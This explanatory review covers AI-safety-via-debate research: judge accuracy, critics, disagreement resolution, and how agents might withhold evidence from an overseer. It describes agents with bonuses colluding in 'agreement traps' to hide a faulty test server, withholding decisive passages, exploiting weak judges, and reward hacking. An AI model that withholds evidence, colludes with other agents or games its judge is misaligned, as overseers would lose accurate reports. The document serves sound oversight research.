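With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor advocate for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it defended the right one. Newer models are probably better at defending wrong answers, which would make consultancy more dangerous.

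Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with language models as debaters. As before, both debaters could read the whole story, which was hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive.

### Judges who could see everything

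*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Judges who couldn't see the article did better after a debate than without any help, but not as well as judges who read the article themselves. Debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone when nothing was hidden from them. Much of the early success therefore seems to have come from showing judges passages they hadn't seen. If the manager can read the relevant logs, reading them is a better first step than arranging a debate about them.

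Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When they let the AI choose which answer to defend, a lone consultant convinced the judge as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. The judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice when the AI faced an opponent.

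### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison case, the proposer argues without a critic.

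The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. The table shows the gain from adding a critic, in points out of 100. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
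|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions.

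Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The judges' scores in the successful pairs were also within 3 points of the critic's, as they would be if the judges had simply copied its verdicts. The researchers later found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, although those cases were probably also harder.

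Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of verdicts. Leaving them out would be risky when evidence is hidden, because in the 2023 debates about stories, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

A published objection is that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tests an assisted grader more than a debate. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial. They chose it because making agents defend answers they think are wrong would unfairly handicap consultancy, and they plan to train models on a zero-sum version as well. The objection seems decisive for withholding, because this critic had no bonus that depended on the verdict and no evidence of its own. A firm can use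 the result to judge when a competent reviewer is useful, but not to predict whether a defect agent with a stake would reveal its clean repeat test.

The score was also criticized for penalizing judges that favor one answer. If half of all solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 50 when it says "correct" half the time, but only about 40 when it says "correct" 90 percent of the time. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to say "correct", so the score could exaggerate the benefit of debate. In reply, the researchers reported gains in plain accuracy of about 8 to 11 points for the three successful pairs, which is a smaller but still substantial benefit.

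### People who start with the wrong belief

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of judges who already hold a belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known science and technology. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had a private document. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

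The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the main debate condition, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Under consultancy, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

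These gains are encouraging but modest. People in the debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of their improvement could have come from merely losing confidence in a false belief. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher and therefore had fewer errors to correct.

The results for AI judges are more mixed than the title suggests. Five commercial models with no assigned beliefs started at 85 to 93 percent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, and the other three did not change significantly. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points when the researchers instructed them to hold a true or a false belief.

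Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The AI judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate. Judges told to hold a false belief may also have been unsure whether to follow the instruction or the arguments. This explanation fits the weak results that Kenton and colleagues found when nothing was hidden from the judges.

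### Letting the two sides settle their disagreement

If fixed positions encourage persuasion over honesty, it might be better to let the agents change their minds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then chose the final answer.

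| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random, and worse than having the judge read two separate cases. The judge contributed almost nothing to the success of disagreement resolution, because it adopted the models' answer on 605 of the 607 questions where they reached agreement. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent on average, slightly more than any of the procedures. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

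Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and warn of "agreement traps" in which both models settle on the wrong answer. Agents with stakes could create such a trap on purpose. If the launch agent and the defect agent would lose their bonuses if the manager replaced the test server, they could both say that the server is fine, and a judge like this one would accept it. A firm might still use the method when the agents have no stake in the answer and the main problem is combining what they know.

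All of these debates were free-form, without cross-examination of saved copies or the prover-estimator rules. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format. Few of the experiments trained models to debate. Carro and colleagues cite two from 2026 that did. In one, training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high ratings without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI ratings.

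### How much of this evidence is about withholding

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests the choice of evidence more directly. Software agents see a whole image and choose which 4 of its 36 squares a weak judge will see. The judge had learned to classify images from random squares. A lone consultant convinced this judge of more wrong answers as it became better at choosing squares, while the accuracy of debate stayed about the same. But when the judge trained on squares that the agents had selected, consultancy did about as well as debate. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory that a naive receiver needs competing agents more than a sophisticated one does.

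The table shows who knew what in each study.

| Study | What the debaters had | What the judge had |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | The same story | Quotes chosen by the debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | The same story | Quotes chosen by the debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues, three tasks | The same article | Passages chosen by the debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues, six tasks | The same question | The same question |
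| Elasky and colleagues | The same task and solution | The same task and solution |
| Carro and colleagues | The same topic, no private text | The same topic, less expertise |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same question, different models | The same question, less expertise |
| *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* | The same image | Four squares chosen by the agents |

None of these studies gave one debater a decisive fact that the other lacked. Jiang and colleagues came closest, because their debaters were different models that may have learned different things, but they did not record what each model knew. Only the experiments with hidden stories, articles or images are relevant to withholding, and they cover the easier case, in which each debater can reveal what the other leaves out. The rest concern judges who lack skill or hold a mistaken belief.

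For the release decision, the evidence therefore supports letting the defect agent read the launch agent's logs. It gives no reason to think a debate would bring out the double charges if the launch agent alone knew about them.

### The missing experiment

To test that case, researchers would need questions that a single passage decides. They would first check that the judge usually answers wrongly without the passage and correctly with it. Both debaters would get the rest of the file, and the researchers would vary four things:

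- Who has the passage: both debaters, only the side it helps, or only the side it hurts.
- The stake: both debaters earn points when the judge is right, or each earns a bonus for winning, which the researchers raise in steps.
- What the others know: the judge and the opponent either do or don't know that one debater has an extra passage.
- The procedure: consultancy, debate, or debate in which each side must answer the other's questions.

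The main measure should be how often the judge receives the passage in usable form before the verdict. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a judge can guess correctly without the evidence.

Suppose that, with a bonus for winning, the passage comes out in 90 percent of debates when both sides have it and in 30 percent when only the side it hurts has it. Suppose also that, without the bonus, this side reveals it 85 percent of the time. The drop from 85 to 30 percent would be the effect of the bonus. The gap between 90 and 30 percent would show how much debate relies on the opponent having the passage too. Researchers would need about 93 debates of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 70 versus 50 percent.

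The result is hard to predict when the judge knows that the passage exists. In theory, the holder should reveal it, because the judge would treat silence as an admission. But if judges infer as little from silence as the language models that Mahmud and colleagues tested, the holder would still gain by withholding the passage.

### What an overseer can check before relying on a debate

Whoever sets up a debate should first list the files that each debater can open, and give both the same access wherever possible. If only one side can read a file, the judge should at least know that it exists.

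Next, the overseer should find out whether the debaters oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes they do. The overseer can plant faults to check whether the debaters share a stake, as in the test-server example. It also helps to look at cases where both debaters back the same answer. In one version of the image experiment, one agent backed the same answer as the other, so neither had anything to gain from the choice of squares, and judges did no better than with random squares.

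On cases with known answers, the overseer should measure how often the judge is right alone, with one agent's report, with two independent reports, after a single critique and after a full debate. It should also work out how often the judge would be right by always siding with the stronger model. If a full debate doesn't beat the simpler options, the firm doesn't need one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise a similar concern in *Confirmation Bias*, where they reanalyse the apparent benefits of an earlier oversight method. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge. The overseer can also include cases in which the critic is wrong, to see whether the judge notices.

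Style can sway the judge too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, with the same evidence available to both debaters. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or rely on an early framing. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style probably matter less. An overseer can test for this effect by rewriting the losing side's case and checking whether the verdict changes.

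A judge who can check facts also needs testing, because a few checks may be worse than none. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, both debaters had the same description of a fictional world, and the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a claim. When the larger of the two judges could ask no questions, the dishonest side won 1.9 percent of debates. With two questions it won 9.4 percent, and with twenty it won none of 39. Sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim and then trusted the side that had made it, and sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected a true claim. The overseer should therefore test the judge with the number of checks it will have in practice, and tell it to check the claims that would change the verdict.

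Finally, the judge shouldn't stop too early. In the 2023 debates about stories, 8 percent of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who ended the debate as soon as they changed their minds, in addition to the quarter that came from judges who stopped after one round. Requiring one more round in either case takes little extra effort and gives the other side a chance to produce the passage that its opponent left out.
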